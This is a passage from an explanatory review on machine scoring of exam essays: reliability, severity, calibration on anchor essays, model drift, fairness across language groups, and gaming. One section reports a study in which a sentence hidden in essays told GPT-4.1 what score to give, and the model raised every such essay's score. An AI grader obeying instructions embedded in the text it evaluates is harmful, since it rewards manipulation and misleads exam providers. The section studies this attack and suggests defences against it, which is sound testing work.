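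Based on the same shares, averaging over five calls would divide only the 8% by five, while averaging over five models would divide all three sources of error by five.

| Scores averaged for each essay | Ranking candidates | Fixed pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one call | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| One model, five calls | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Three models, one call each | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Five models, one call each | 0.93 | 0.88 |

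If five calls are available, using five different models is therefore much better than calling one model five times. But these coefficients measure consistency, and consistent scores can still be wrong. The average of all twelve models' scores would still have been about 88 points below the human reference.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, adds the wording of the prompt to the analysis, using simulated scores for short requests written by learners of English. Repeated runs of one prompt and model agreed at about 0.93, but the ranking coefficient for that combination was only 0.74 once differences between prompts and models counted as error. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while using two prompts and two models, with one run each, raised it to 0.88. These figures don't measure the reliability of real models, because Kishore chose the amounts of error in advance. Kishore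 also built a bias toward longer answers into the simulated machine scores, and neither these coefficients nor the usual agreement measures detected it.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) analysed responses to real exam tasks, using the AP Chinese texts from the study by Jiao and colleagues. With two stories and two e-mails per student, the ranking coefficient was 0.81 for two human raters and 0.71 for two models. A third rater or model added little.

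The choice of writing task was also a large source of error, because students do better on some tasks than on others, and only setting more tasks can reduce that error. Human raters agreed at about 0.85 on a given e-mail, but one rater's score on one e-mail had a coefficient of only 0.54 as a measure of how well the student writes such e-mails in general. For the models, the figures were 0.65 and 0.29.

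Song and colleagues also calculated that a panel of one human and two models was more reliable than a panel of three models. For e-mails, however, adding a second model to a panel of one human and one model lowered reliability, because the human's share of the average fell from a half to a third. The exact figures are uncertain because the study used 30 students, two human raters and older models.

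### Does it score at the raters' level?

On the Brazilian essays, the twelve models had similar correlations, from 0.47 to 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points. That gap amounts to more than 40 points on each of the five criteria, more than a full step on the scoring scale. Llama 3.3 was 30 points too generous, and the other eleven models were too harsh.

Trained raters of the American essays differed much less in severity than the models did. On each task, the two raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the eleven models' averages differed by 15% to 33%. All eleven models were harsher than the raters on all four tasks. Eleven scorers will spread further apart than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which allow for this. By that measure, the models' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

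Raters on a language exam may differ more than this. In the AP Chinese study by Jiao and colleagues, the two certified raters' overall scores averaged about 3.5 and 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 6. The ten models' averages ranged from 2.5 for Gemini 2.0 to 3.6 for ChatGPT 3.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average fell between the two raters', so it would look slightly lenient compared with the stricter rater but harsh compared with the other. A severity test therefore needs reference scores from several raters.

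Harsh scoring remains common in newer models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on seven collections with graded human ratings. On six of them, all three models gave lower scores on average than the human raters. On ELLIPSE, one of the seven, which contains essays by learners of English, the models matched the human rating exactly in 14% to 30% of judgements, while a human rater matched the other raters exactly in 51%.

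But not all LLMs score harshly. Of the 18 downloadable models that Rangel and Davalos tested, 12 scored below the raters. The models' average scores ranged from 0.49 points below the raters' to 0.28 above on a six-point scale, and two DeepSeek-V4 models differed by 0.32. Four of the five models that scored the Italian essays were too generous.

A model's severity also depends on the instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the models kept nearly the same order from harsh to lenient, but rewording the English rubrics changed the order considerably. Asking for one overall score instead of five criterion scores moved some models' average scores by up to 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores. An exam provider must therefore measure severity with the exact rubric, prompt and type of essay it will use.

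### Calibrating on anchor essays

If a machine's scores are too low or too high on average, the provider can correct them with anchor essays, which have trusted human scores. Suppose the human scores on the anchors have a mean of 12 out of 20 and a standard deviation of 3, while the machine's have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. If the machine gives a new essay 13, the three usual methods correct that score differently.

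| Method | Rule | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean offset | Add the difference between the two means | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| Linear equating | Match the spread as well as the mean | 12 + (3/2) × (13 − 10) = 16.5 |
| Equipercentile mapping | Give the human score that has the same rank | 16, if 13 beats 92% of the machine's anchor scores and 16 beats 92% of the raters' |

The equipercentile rule can be written as

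corrected score = H⁻¹(M(machine score)),

where M gives the share of the machine's anchor scores at or below a value, and H⁻¹ finds the human score with the same share at or below it. The scoring method in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) ends with this step and then rounds to the nearest allowed score. Equipercentile mapping can correct a machine that is harsh only with good essays, but it needs enough anchors at every level to estimate both distributions.

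On the Brazilian essays, the simple offset achieved most of the improvement with 100 anchors. Linear equating added a small gain that could have been due to chance, and equipercentile mapping did worse than the offset.

The offset also needed surprisingly few anchors to reduce the typical error, which was 191 points without calibration, 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. These results fit a simple formula, in which n is the number of anchors:

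typical error ≈ 159.5 × √(1 + 1/n).

The 159.5 points come from disagreements with the reference about individual essays, which a constant correction cannot remove. Adding anchors reduces only the 1/n term, so the total error soon stops falling.

For a pass mark, though, 10 anchors are far too few. The estimated offset has a standard error of about 160/√10, or 50 points, and any error in the offset shifts every candidate's score by the same amount. With 100 anchors, the standard error is about 16 points, and reducing it to 5 would take about 1,000 anchors. A provider can do the same calculation for any exam once it knows the standard deviation of the differences between machine and human scores.

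Calibration can also make large errors more common. When Rangel and Davalos moved the score boundaries of their best single model, which gave only whole-number scores, the share of essays scored at least two levels off rose from 7% to 20%.

### Errors at the pass mark

The worked example with 100 essays shows that QWK gives little information about pass-or-fail decisions. The machine's QWK is 0.76 wherever the pass mark is set, but its pass-or-fail errors change with the pass mark.

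| Pass mark | Should pass | Wrongly fail | Wrongly pass | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 96% |
| Level 3 | 70 | 6 | 6 | 88% |
| Level 4 | 25 | 6 | 6 | 88% |
| Level 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 97% |

The share of correct decisions can also mislead. It is highest with the pass mark at level 5, where the machine fails all three candidates who should pass. With the pass mark at level 4, the machine wrongly fails only six candidates, but they are 24% of those who should pass. A provider should therefore report wrongful fails as a share of the candidates who should pass and wrongful passes as a share of those who should fail.

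Severity can greatly increase the number of people wrongly failed. If the machine scored every essay one level lower, that number would rise from 6 to 45 with the pass mark at level 3.

Sunkavalli found errors on this scale with Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the inexpensive models, when he set a pass mark of 600 out of 1000 for the Brazilian essays. He used 100 anchors for each calibration. The figures below are shares of all essays.

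| Calibration | Wrongly fail | Wrongly pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile mapping | 14% | 14% |

Without calibration, Nova Lite was less accurate than a program that passed every essay. It was wrong on 57% of the essays, while such a program would have been wrong on at most 44%, because at least 56% deserved to pass.

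The offset removed most of the wrongful fails, but about a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark. Since at most 44% of essays deserved to fail, more than a third of those that did passed anyway. Equipercentile mapping also often passed essays that deserved to fail, and it wrongly failed the same number because it makes the machine's pass rate match the human one.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the reference, a single human score of unknown quality. Sunkavalli therefore repeated the test, without calibration, on an American task scored by two trained raters. He used the second rater's scores as the standard and set the pass mark at 4 out of 6. The models wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays (median 66%), while the first rater wrongly failed 4%. Sunkavalli added all the calibration and pass-mark tests after registering the study, so they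 are exploratory, but the gap between models and raters is too large to be an artifact of the analysis. He concludes that none of the twelve models should make pass-or-fail decisions alone, even after calibration.

Some reliability statistics can be mistaken for the share of correct decisions. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined one from generalizability theory, the dependability index for a pass mark, which normally lies between 0 and 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers, constructed so that the right marks were known. It made the right pass-or-fail decision on 90% to 96% of them, depending on the pass mark, but the index was only 0.52 to 0.74. Even if every mark had been correct, the index would have been 0.54 to 0.68.

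The index is low because it also counts variation between marking checklist items as error, and because it compares squared distances from the pass mark, which don't translate into a probability of a correct decision. Zhu recommends reporting false acceptances and false rejections against trusted scores. An essay exam provider should calculate the same two rates for an independent rater, using reference scores that the rater didn't contribute to.

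### What happens when the model changes

Companies often replace hosted models and sometimes change a model without changing its name. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays.

| Change | Shift in average score | QWK before | QWK after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
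| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. They went in both directions, even between successive versions of Claude Sonnet, so the effect of one update can't be used to predict the effect of the next. Sunkavalli used a single hosting service, so he couldn't tell whether a shift came from the model or from the software that runs it. A newer model may also agree less with raters. In the tests by Rangel and Davalos, GLM-5.3 had a QWK of 0.50, down from 0.60 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

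QWK clearly changed in four of the five updates. Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change severity but leave QWK about the same, so that a provider watching only QWK would miss them, but this held only for the Llama models. Llama 3.3 scored 30 points above the reference and Llama 4 scored 40 points below it. These distances are similar, and QWK ignores whether scores are too high or too low. A candidate just above the pass mark under Llama 3.3 could still have failed under Llama 4.

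If a provider had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 without recalibrating, candidates would have appeared to get worse by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation. In a simulation, calibrating each version on 100 anchors removed this false decline on average, with a standard error of 6.6 points. That error is much smaller than the 16 points for matching a model to human scores, probably because two versions of a model tend to misjudge the same essays, and those misjudgments cancel when the provider compares them.

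### A monitoring procedure

Anchor essays can also reveal such changes after an exam starts using a machine. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of automated evaluation systems, explains why the anchors and their human scores must never change. If the machine's average score drops in a live session but stays the same on the anchors, the candidates or tasks have probably changed. If the average drops on the anchors, the machine has changed. The anchors must also stay out of the machine's training, prompt and calibration, so a provider needs a separate set for monitoring.

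For a certification exam, the procedure could be:

1. Use a fixed, dated version of the model where the company offers one, and record the prompt, the settings and the date.
2. Have the machine score the monitoring anchors several times, and keep each essay's average as its baseline. The anchors should include many essays near the pass mark.
3. Score the anchors again on a regular schedule, and before using any new model, prompt or setting.
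4. Subtract each essay's baseline from its new score, and test whether the average difference is zero with a paired t-test. If 100 anchors drop by an average of 0.5 marks and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 1.5/√100 = 0.15. The drop is more than three times that, so it is very unlikely to be chance.
5. Count how many anchors have crossed the pass mark. A new version could be harsher with weak essays and more generous with strong ones while its average stayed the same.
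6. If the change exceeds a limit set in advance, go back to the old version, or recalibrate the new one and repeat the pass-mark test before it scores candidates.

A provider that runs its own encoder should get identical scores in step 4, so any difference means someone has changed the system. With a hosted model, the old version may no longer be available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through his study, before the American essays were scored.

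The number of anchor essays needed depends on the smallest shift worth detecting. In the five version changes, the differences for individual essays had standard deviations of between 47 and 104 points. Even with a standard deviation of 104, the average difference across 20 essays has a standard error of only 23 points, so a shift of 133 is unmistakable. For the smallest shift, 19 points, a standard deviation of 47 gives a standard error of 10.5 with 20 essays, and the test would miss the shift more than half the time. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7 and the test would almost always detect it. Sunkavalli's simulations gave similar results. With 20 essays, the test detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, and with about 100 it detected the smallest 99% of the time.

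For a 90% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level, a provider needs roughly

10.5 × (standard deviation of the differences / smallest shift that matters)²

anchors. If the standard deviation is 1.5 marks and half a mark matters, that is about 95 essays. Detecting a quarter of a mark would take about 380.

At the 5% level, a machine that hasn't changed will fail one test in twenty. A provider that tests every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Using the 1% level instead lowers this to 11% but raises the number of anchors in the example from 95 to about 134.

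Monitoring agreement is less effective than monitoring average scores. For the 133-point shift, Sunkavalli found that a QWK check with 20 essays caught the change 77% of the time and couldn't show whether scores had gone up or down. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set after every change of model and continuing if kappa has moved by less than 0.05. If applied to the QWK figures in the table of version changes, this rule would have accepted three of the five new models, including Llama 4, which gave scores 71 points lower than the model it replaced.

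## Checking fairness, manipulation and unusual answers

A model can agree well with human raters overall and still score some candidates unfairly. It may score speakers of certain languages too low, score essays with unusual mistakes inaccurately, or give high scores to candidates who have learned which features raise them. QWK may not reveal these problems, because they often affect few candidates and errors in opposite directions can cancel.

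### Three measures of fairness

Suppose a machine scores 100 essays from each of two groups. Raters gave group X mostly 3s and 4s and group Y mostly 2s and 3s. The error is the machine's score minus the rater's, and no error is larger than one level.

| Rater's score | Group X, essays | Group X, mean error | Group Y, essays | Group Y, mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | +0.5 | 50 | +0.1 |
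| 3 | 40 | 0.0 | 40 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 50 | −0.5 | 10 | −0.9 |
| All | 100 | −0.2 | 100 | −0.2 |

In both groups, exact agreement is 70%, QWK is 0.59 and the machine scores 0.2 levels too low on average. But among candidates with the same human score, the machine always scores those in group Y 0.4 levels lower than those in group X. With the pass mark at 3, it wrongly fails 16 of the 50 candidates in group Y who should pass and none of the 90 in group X. The averages don't show this because the machine also compresses scores toward the middle. This lowers the scores of group X's many strong essays and raises those of group Y's many weak ones, which cancels out the harsher marking of group Y.

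The TCF study uses three measures from Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*:

- Overall score accuracy compares the groups' mean squared errors. Both are 0.30 in the example, so it finds no difference.
- Overall score difference compares the groups' mean errors. Both are −0.2, so it finds no difference either.
- Conditional score difference compares the errors of candidates who have the same human score. In the example, the gap is 0.4 levels.

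Each measure is usually reported as an R², the share of the variation in the errors (or squared errors) that group membership explains. For the conditional measure, R² is the share that group membership explains beyond what the human score explains. In the example, the three values are 0, 0 and 0.11.

Loukina and colleagues tried the measures on simulated scorers for a spoken English test taken by speakers of six languages. One scorer used only the candidate's home country and the country where they took the test. Although this is extremely unfair, the two overall measures were only 0.01 and 0.002, while the conditional measure was 0.21.

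Another simulated scorer added random noise to the human score without using any information about the candidate's language. It still scored German speakers 0.13 standard deviations too low and Japanese speakers 0.11 too high, both beyond the usual warning limit of 0.10. This happened because the German speakers had unusually high human scores, the Japanese speakers had unusually low ones, and the scorer pulled both towards the middle. The differences almost disappeared when the researchers compared samples with the same mix of human scores. A gap in mean error may therefore come from this pull towards the middle rather than from bias against a group. However, a scorer that assigned scores at random also passed the conditional measure, so passing it doesn't show that a scorer is accurate.

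### Fairness in the TCF study

Wilkens and colleagues applied the three measures to their eight systems. They grouped candidates by gender, writing task and the language they use most in daily life, which for some is French. They found no bias in either the full set of two-rater essays or the 961 essays with many raters. They also found no substantial differences between versions of the exam, such as those for Canada and for French citizenship.

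Small biases appeared on the 791 essays where the two raters were two levels apart. Language explained up to 0.20 of the variation in squared error, 0.15 of the variation in error and 0.11 on the conditional measure, though these maximums did not all come from the same system. The writing task explained up to 0.13, but only in one of the ten versions of each system, which the researchers had trained on different parts of the data. With eight systems, three measures and ten versions, a few such results would occur by chance. Gender had no effect even on these essays.

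The study found no bias on the 961 essays, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out small differences. The best system's errors on these essays have a standard deviation of about 0.6 levels, so the mean error for a language with 50 candidates is uncertain by about 0.17 levels in either direction. If the machine scored that group 0.1 levels too low on average, the bias could easily go undetected. Most groups are too small to test at all because TCF candidates speak more than 200 languages. The measures also treat the human scores as correct, so they can't detect a bias that the machine shares with the raters.

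### First-language bias in language models

The largest recent test on learner essays did find a difference between language groups. Gayed compared his fine-tuned Gemma model's scores on TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages, with 1,100 essays for each language. The table shows the share of essays that the model put in the official band for six of these languages.

| First language | All essays | Low | Medium | High |
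|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 76.5% | 20.0% | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| French | 75.9% | 46.0% | 76.4% | 79.3% |
| Spanish | 77.5% | 44.3% | 84.2% | 75.1% |
| Chinese | 78.5% | 57.1% | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| Korean | 79.2% | 74.0% | 88.5% | 57.7% |
| Japanese | 79.1% | 63.9% | 91.9% | 51.6% |

In every band, the model gave speakers of the four European languages higher average scores than speakers of the three East Asian languages, although the first column suggests equal treatment, with slightly better results for the East Asian languages. On the model's scale from 0 to 5, the gap was 0.30 points for high essays, 0.33 for medium ones and 0.21 for low ones. The model put almost half of the high essays by Japanese speakers in a lower band, compared with about one in seven of those by German speakers. It also moved low essays up more often when the writer spoke a European language, though the German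 figure comes from only 15 essays.

The model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. The mix of languages in the training essays doesn't explain this difference, because Korean speakers had written 56 of those essays and Spanish speakers 52.

Some of the gap may reflect real differences in quality. The bands are wide, and 61% of the German speakers' essays were in the high band compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers', so a German speaker's medium essay is more likely to be near the top of its band. Regression to the mean has a similar effect, because it pulls each group's true scores towards that group's own average. A rough calculation, assuming normally distributed scores and a reliability of 0.8, suggests that these two effects could produce about half of the gap in the medium band. Gayed can't determine how much of the gap reflects quality,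 because the public collection contains only the bands. An exam provider with two independent ratings could group essays by the first rater's exact score, then check whether the machine separates the language groups more than the second rater does.

Gayed also describes a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, who tested a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 880 essays from the same collection, 220 by speakers of each of four languages. The model was more lenient than the raters towards all four groups, and most lenient towards German speakers, by 0.29 standard deviations. Two different models therefore favoured German speakers, but the studies aren't independent evidence because both used the same official bands.

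For prompted models, the evidence is mixed. Yancey and colleagues found no significant difference in GPT-4's scoring of Duolingo essays by gender or first language. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had GPT-4o score 5,592 essays by American pupils, about 10% of them non-native speakers of English. In separate sessions, the model predicted each writer's gender and language background. Gender had almost no effect on scoring errors. Language background affected errors only on essays where the model had predicted it correctly. On those essays, it explained 0.02 of the variation in squared error, 0.06 of the variation in error and 0.09 on the conditional measure, and errors for non-native writers were about 0.2 points larger on a six-point scale.

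This doesn't show that GPT-4o marks people differently because it recognizes them as non-native. The non-native writers it recognizes are probably those whose English differs most from a native speaker's, and their essays may be harder to score for that reason. Its guesses were also right only about 82% of the time, whereas calling every writer native would have been right 90% of the time.

Training a scoring model on enough answers from each group seems to help prevent bias. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (2025) trained BERT on school science answers, varying the proportion written by English learners. It found no bias on questions with about 1,000 or 30,000 answers from learners, but possible problems on those with about 200. The answers were not essays, so these numbers are only a rough guide for a language exam.

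### Errors and length as substitutes for communication

Group comparisons can't protect a candidate whose difficulty the exam hasn't recorded. Wilkens and colleagues looked at essays that their best system had scored far too low. In one, the writer reports a burglary in understandable French with many misspellings, such as "mont sanc" for "mon sac" (my bag). Raters gave it B1, but the system gave it A1. In another, the writer typed "è" almost everywhere that French has "e". A French speaker can read it easily, and raters placed it at B1 or B2, but the system again gave it A1. The researchers suggest that the writer may have had a keyboard problem or an eye condition that nobody had noted at registration.

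The model relies on spelling because spelling usually improves with proficiency. In the essays that the researchers annotated by hand, vocabulary and spelling errors fell from roughly 35 per 100 words at A1 to 14 at B1 and 3 at C2. A writer with B1 fluency and A1 spelling doesn't fit this pattern and can be scored far too low. For example, the invented formula from the first section gives B1 to a 150-word essay with 5 errors per 100 words. If a faulty keyboard adds another 15 errors per 100 words, the score becomes 2.5 + 1.5 − 4.0 = 0, which is below A1, although the candidate's French hasn't changed.

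Measurement specialists call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a score reflects the ability the exam is supposed to measure. Correlations are a weak test of it. Averaged over the 48 text features, the machines' scores correlated with the features only 0.01 to 0.03 more strongly than the reference levels did. By that test, the machines used the features much as raters do, yet they still misjudged the two essays. On essays where the raters were two levels apart, the difference grew to about 0.05, and the raters' own scores followed the features less closely than the reference levels did. Wilkens and colleagues think raters use other information in such cases.

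Scoring that relies on errors or length also affects how people prepare. Once candidates learn to write more, length is no longer a sign of better writing. If errors lower the score too much, candidates will avoid difficult sentences. The model's agreement with raters on older essays would not predict either effect.

An exam provider can correct the spelling or shorten wordy passages in a sample of essays, without changing the message, and compare how far the machine's and the raters' scores move. The provider should also read every test essay on which the machine was two or more levels off. In the TCF study, the best system was this far off on only about 1% of essays, but that is still a few hundred out of 27,683.

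### Two Estonian school exams

Counting errors is reasonable when a criterion is about errors. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) compared error counting with prompting on trial exams that two national cohorts took in 2024. They used 781 essays from ninth-graders and 764 from twelfth-graders, each with two human scores. The exams test Estonian as a first language, so most of the writers were not second-language learners.

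The rubric has nine categories, each scored from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 27. Four concern content and structure, such as argumentation and the use of sources. Two cover vocabulary and sentence construction, and three cover spelling, punctuation and formatting. The researchers gave each model the official criteria for one category at a time, without scored examples. For the five language categories, they also trained regression models on computed features, many of them counts of automatic corrections.

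The regression models came closer than the language models to the human scores on punctuation, spelling and formatting. They had the advantage of being trained on essays from the same exam, and they could give decimal scores while the language models gave whole numbers. The language models' totals compared with the raters' as follows.

| Exam and model | Mean difference from raters | Mean absolute error | Totals within the human range |
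|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth grade, Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| Ninth grade, Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| Ninth grade, GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| Ninth grade, GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| Ninth grade, o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| Twelfth grade, Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| Twelfth grade, GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |
| Twelfth grade, GPT-4.1 told to be stricter | +4.27 | 4.69 | 39% |

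Karjus and colleagues defined the human range generously. They added up the lower of the two human scores in each category to get the bottom of the range, and the higher scores to get the top. For example, if both raters give a total of 16, but each scores three categories one point higher than the other does, the range runs from 13 to 19. Even so, about a third or more of the models' totals fell outside the human range. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that the models always stayed within it.

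In the study, "bias" means average severity. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the ninth-graders too harshly and the twelfth-graders too leniently, and asking GPT-4.1 to be stricter hardly helped. The researchers knew the pupils' sex but didn't compare scoring errors between boys and girls, so the study provides no evidence about fairness to groups. All five models are now outdated.

### Nonsense, memorized text and off-topic answers

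Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT and the best-known critic of machine scoring, argued that the scoring programs of the time rewarded length and pretentious vocabulary instead of meaning. In 2014 he and a group of students built BABEL, a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical but meaningless essays. Commercial scoring programs, including e-rater in a practice service for the GRE, gave these essays high marks. Researchers at ETS, which developed e-rater, later built a detector for such essays.

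Perelman's experiment showed that a machine could agree with human raters on ordinary essays without checking whether the essays made sense. This matters even though no candidate could run BABEL in an exam room and a human rater would have noticed its nonsense at once. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) cites later studies in which stock phrases or off-topic text had an outsized effect on machine scores. Language models process much more of a text's meaning than e-rater did then, but a provider still has to test whether its system uses that meaning when scoring.

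Machines that don't receive the task handle off-topic answers poorly. Wilkens and colleagues state that their systems can't detect them. Such a machine might give C1 to a fluent off-topic text that TCF raters could mark "A1 not reached". A provider can test for this problem by pairing good essays with the wrong tasks and scoring them again. If the scores barely fall, relevance has little effect on the machine's scores. The test needs no new essays or ratings, and it also works for prompted models.

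Memorized answers are harder to catch because they may be on topic and well written. In the Estonian study, GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for the twelfth-grade exam and then scored them. It gave 19 of them full marks, while the pupils' essays it scored under the same instructions averaged 18.2 out of 27. A model may favour its own writing, but the result also shows that a polished text can satisfy a rubric no matter who wrote it. Providers can compare each answer with other candidates' answers and with published sample essays, and change the tasks often. A rater can also check cases where two texts by the same candidate differ suddenly in quality, though such a difference doesn't prove cheating.

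To detect padding, the provider can search for repeated passages and check whether adding irrelevant sentences to test essays raises their scores. The provider also needs simple checks for blank answers, copied task instructions and texts in the wrong language before scoring begins. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) describes a school test in which human scorers receive unusual responses and those the machine scores with low confidence. Sending only the low-confidence responses would not be enough, because a machine that doesn't take the task into account can score a fluent, off-topic essay with high confidence.

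### Instructions hidden in the essay

A prompted LLM receives both the rubric and the essay as text and may not distinguish between them. If a candidate writes a sentence telling the grader what score to give, the model may follow that instruction. This attack is called prompt injection. An encoder isn't vulnerable to it because it only turns text into a score and doesn't follow instructions.

Karjus and colleagues tested the risk by adding one such sentence to 100 randomly chosen ninth-grade essays and having GPT-4.1 score them again. Every essay gained at least 2 points out of 27, and the largest gain was 16. The average gain was 6.4 points, or roughly 70% of the points still available to an average essay. The prompt contained no protection against such sentences, and the researchers tried only one model and one sentence, so the result doesn't show how a current model with a careful prompt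 would respond.

Providers can instruct the model to treat everything in the essay as writing to be scored, and use a separate program to search for text addressed to a grader. Neither measure is certain to work, so providers should repeat the Estonian experiment with their own model and prompt, using many different sentences, and again after every update. A rater who reads the essay will usually notice an attempt to manipulate the model. A rater should also decide what happens to a flagged essay, since a candidate writing about artificial intelligence may have a good reason to quote an instruction.

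## Deciding what role the machine may have

The more a machine's score influences a candidate's result, the stronger the evidence for it has to be. Using a machine to mark alone therefore requires more evidence than using one to check human marking, as Joanna Williamson (2026) argues in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual. An exam provider has four main options for the machine's role.

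### Four possible roles

Using the machine as the sole scorer removes all routine human rating, but then nobody reads the essays and notices an off-topic answer or a hidden instruction to the model. The provider needs good evidence for every criterion, every score level and every large group of candidates. It must also compare the machine with the whole procedure it replaces, which often uses two raters.

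When the machine is one of two scorers, a person gives the other rating and another human rater resolves large differences. This reduces the number of human ratings by almost half. The machine should be at least as accurate as the rater it replaces, and it should tend to make errors on different essays from the remaining rater. The provider can test both requirements by comparing how closely human-machine pairs and pairs of human raters match reference scores from other people.

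A machine can also act as a check on a single rater. The rater's score counts, but if it differs greatly from the machine's, another rater scores the essay. Since the machine never sets the final score, the main evidence needed is that rater errors are more common among the essays it flags than among the rest. Rater errors on essays the machine doesn't flag go uncorrected.

Finally, the machine can score only the clear cases and leave the others to raters. This can eliminate most of the human ratings, but the provider has to know how often the machine is wrong on the essays it classifies as clear, especially near the pass mark, because no rater reads them.

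### Counting ratings and errors in 1,000 essays

Suppose a machine and a human rater each score the same 1,000 essays on a six-level scale. Each gives the right level to 650 essays and is one level off on the other 350. They disagree on 49% of the essays, about as often as the TCF's human raters disagreed with each other.

| Outcome | Essays |
|---|---|
| Both right | 420 |
| Only the rater right | 230 |
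| Only the machine right | 230 |
| Both wrong in the same direction, so their scores match | 90 |
| Both wrong in opposite directions, two levels apart | 30 |

We assume that two human raters would produce the same pattern and, generously, that an adjudicator always finds the right level. If both scores count and nobody adjudicates, the final score is their average. For the clear-case procedure, we assume that the machine scores 700 essays with high confidence and gets 525 of them right, and that raters get 180 of the other 300 right.

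| Procedure | Human ratings | Right level | Half a level off | One level off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters, adjudication if more than one level apart | 2,030 | 450 | 460 | 90 |
| Machine alone | 0 | 650 | 0 | 350 |
| Rater and machine, adjudication if more than one level apart | 1,030 | 450 | 460 | 90 |
| Rater and machine, adjudication of every difference | 1,490 | 910 | 0 | 90 |
| Rater's score counts, machine checks for differences of more than one level | 1,030 | 680 | 0 | 320 |
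| Machine scores 700 clear cases, one rater scores each of the rest | 300 | 705 | 0 | 295 |

The machine alone gets more essays exactly right than the averaged pairs do, but its errors are larger. Its mean squared error is 0.35, compared with about 0.21 for a rater and a machine together. Half-level errors can still matter if the exam rounds half levels down, because every essay that one of the two scorers placed a level too low then loses the full level.

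Adjudicating every difference removes these errors but saves only about a quarter of the ratings. Williamson warns that human review can cancel the efficiency that made automation attractive. Using the machine only as a check costs as much as averaging its score with the rater's and leaves more errors of a full level, but it makes sense when the provider doesn't yet trust how severely the machine scores.

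Every procedure that compares two scores leaves ninety errors uncorrected, because in those cases both scorers give the same wrong level and an adjudicator has no difference to resolve.

A low disagreement rate can hide more of these shared errors. Suppose the developers train the machine on this exam's past scores, and it learns the raters' habits. Both scorers are now right on 500 essays, each is the only one right on another 150, and both are wrong in the same direction on 190 and in opposite directions on 10. Each scorer is still right on 650 essays, and disagreement has fallen from 49% to 31%, but the shared errors have more than doubled.

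A rater and a machine may make different errors, because TCF raters seem to look beyond countable features when an essay is hard to place. Wilkens and colleagues think combining the two would probably improve the scores, but they didn't test a combined score.

A provider can measure shared errors by having several other raters score a random sample of the essays on which rater and machine agreed. In the first version of the example, 90 of the 510 matching scores (18%) are wrong. Estimating that share to within five percentage points takes about 220 essays. In live marking, the rater must also score each essay before seeing the machine's score. Otherwise the two may agree because the machine's score influenced the rater.

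### Can the machine signal its own doubt?

A machine that scores only clear cases needs a reliable measure of certainty. An encoder that gives a probability for each level seems to provide one. Its probabilities are calibrated if they match how often its chosen levels are correct. For example, of the essays where it gives its chosen level a probability of 80%, it should score about 80% correctly.

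Expected calibration error is a common measure of the mismatch. To calculate it, researchers group essays by the probability the model assigns to its score being correct, find the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of correct scores, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model assigns an average probability of 0.90 to its scores for 600 essays and 80% of those scores are correct, and assigns an average of 0.60 for another 400 and 55% are correct. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

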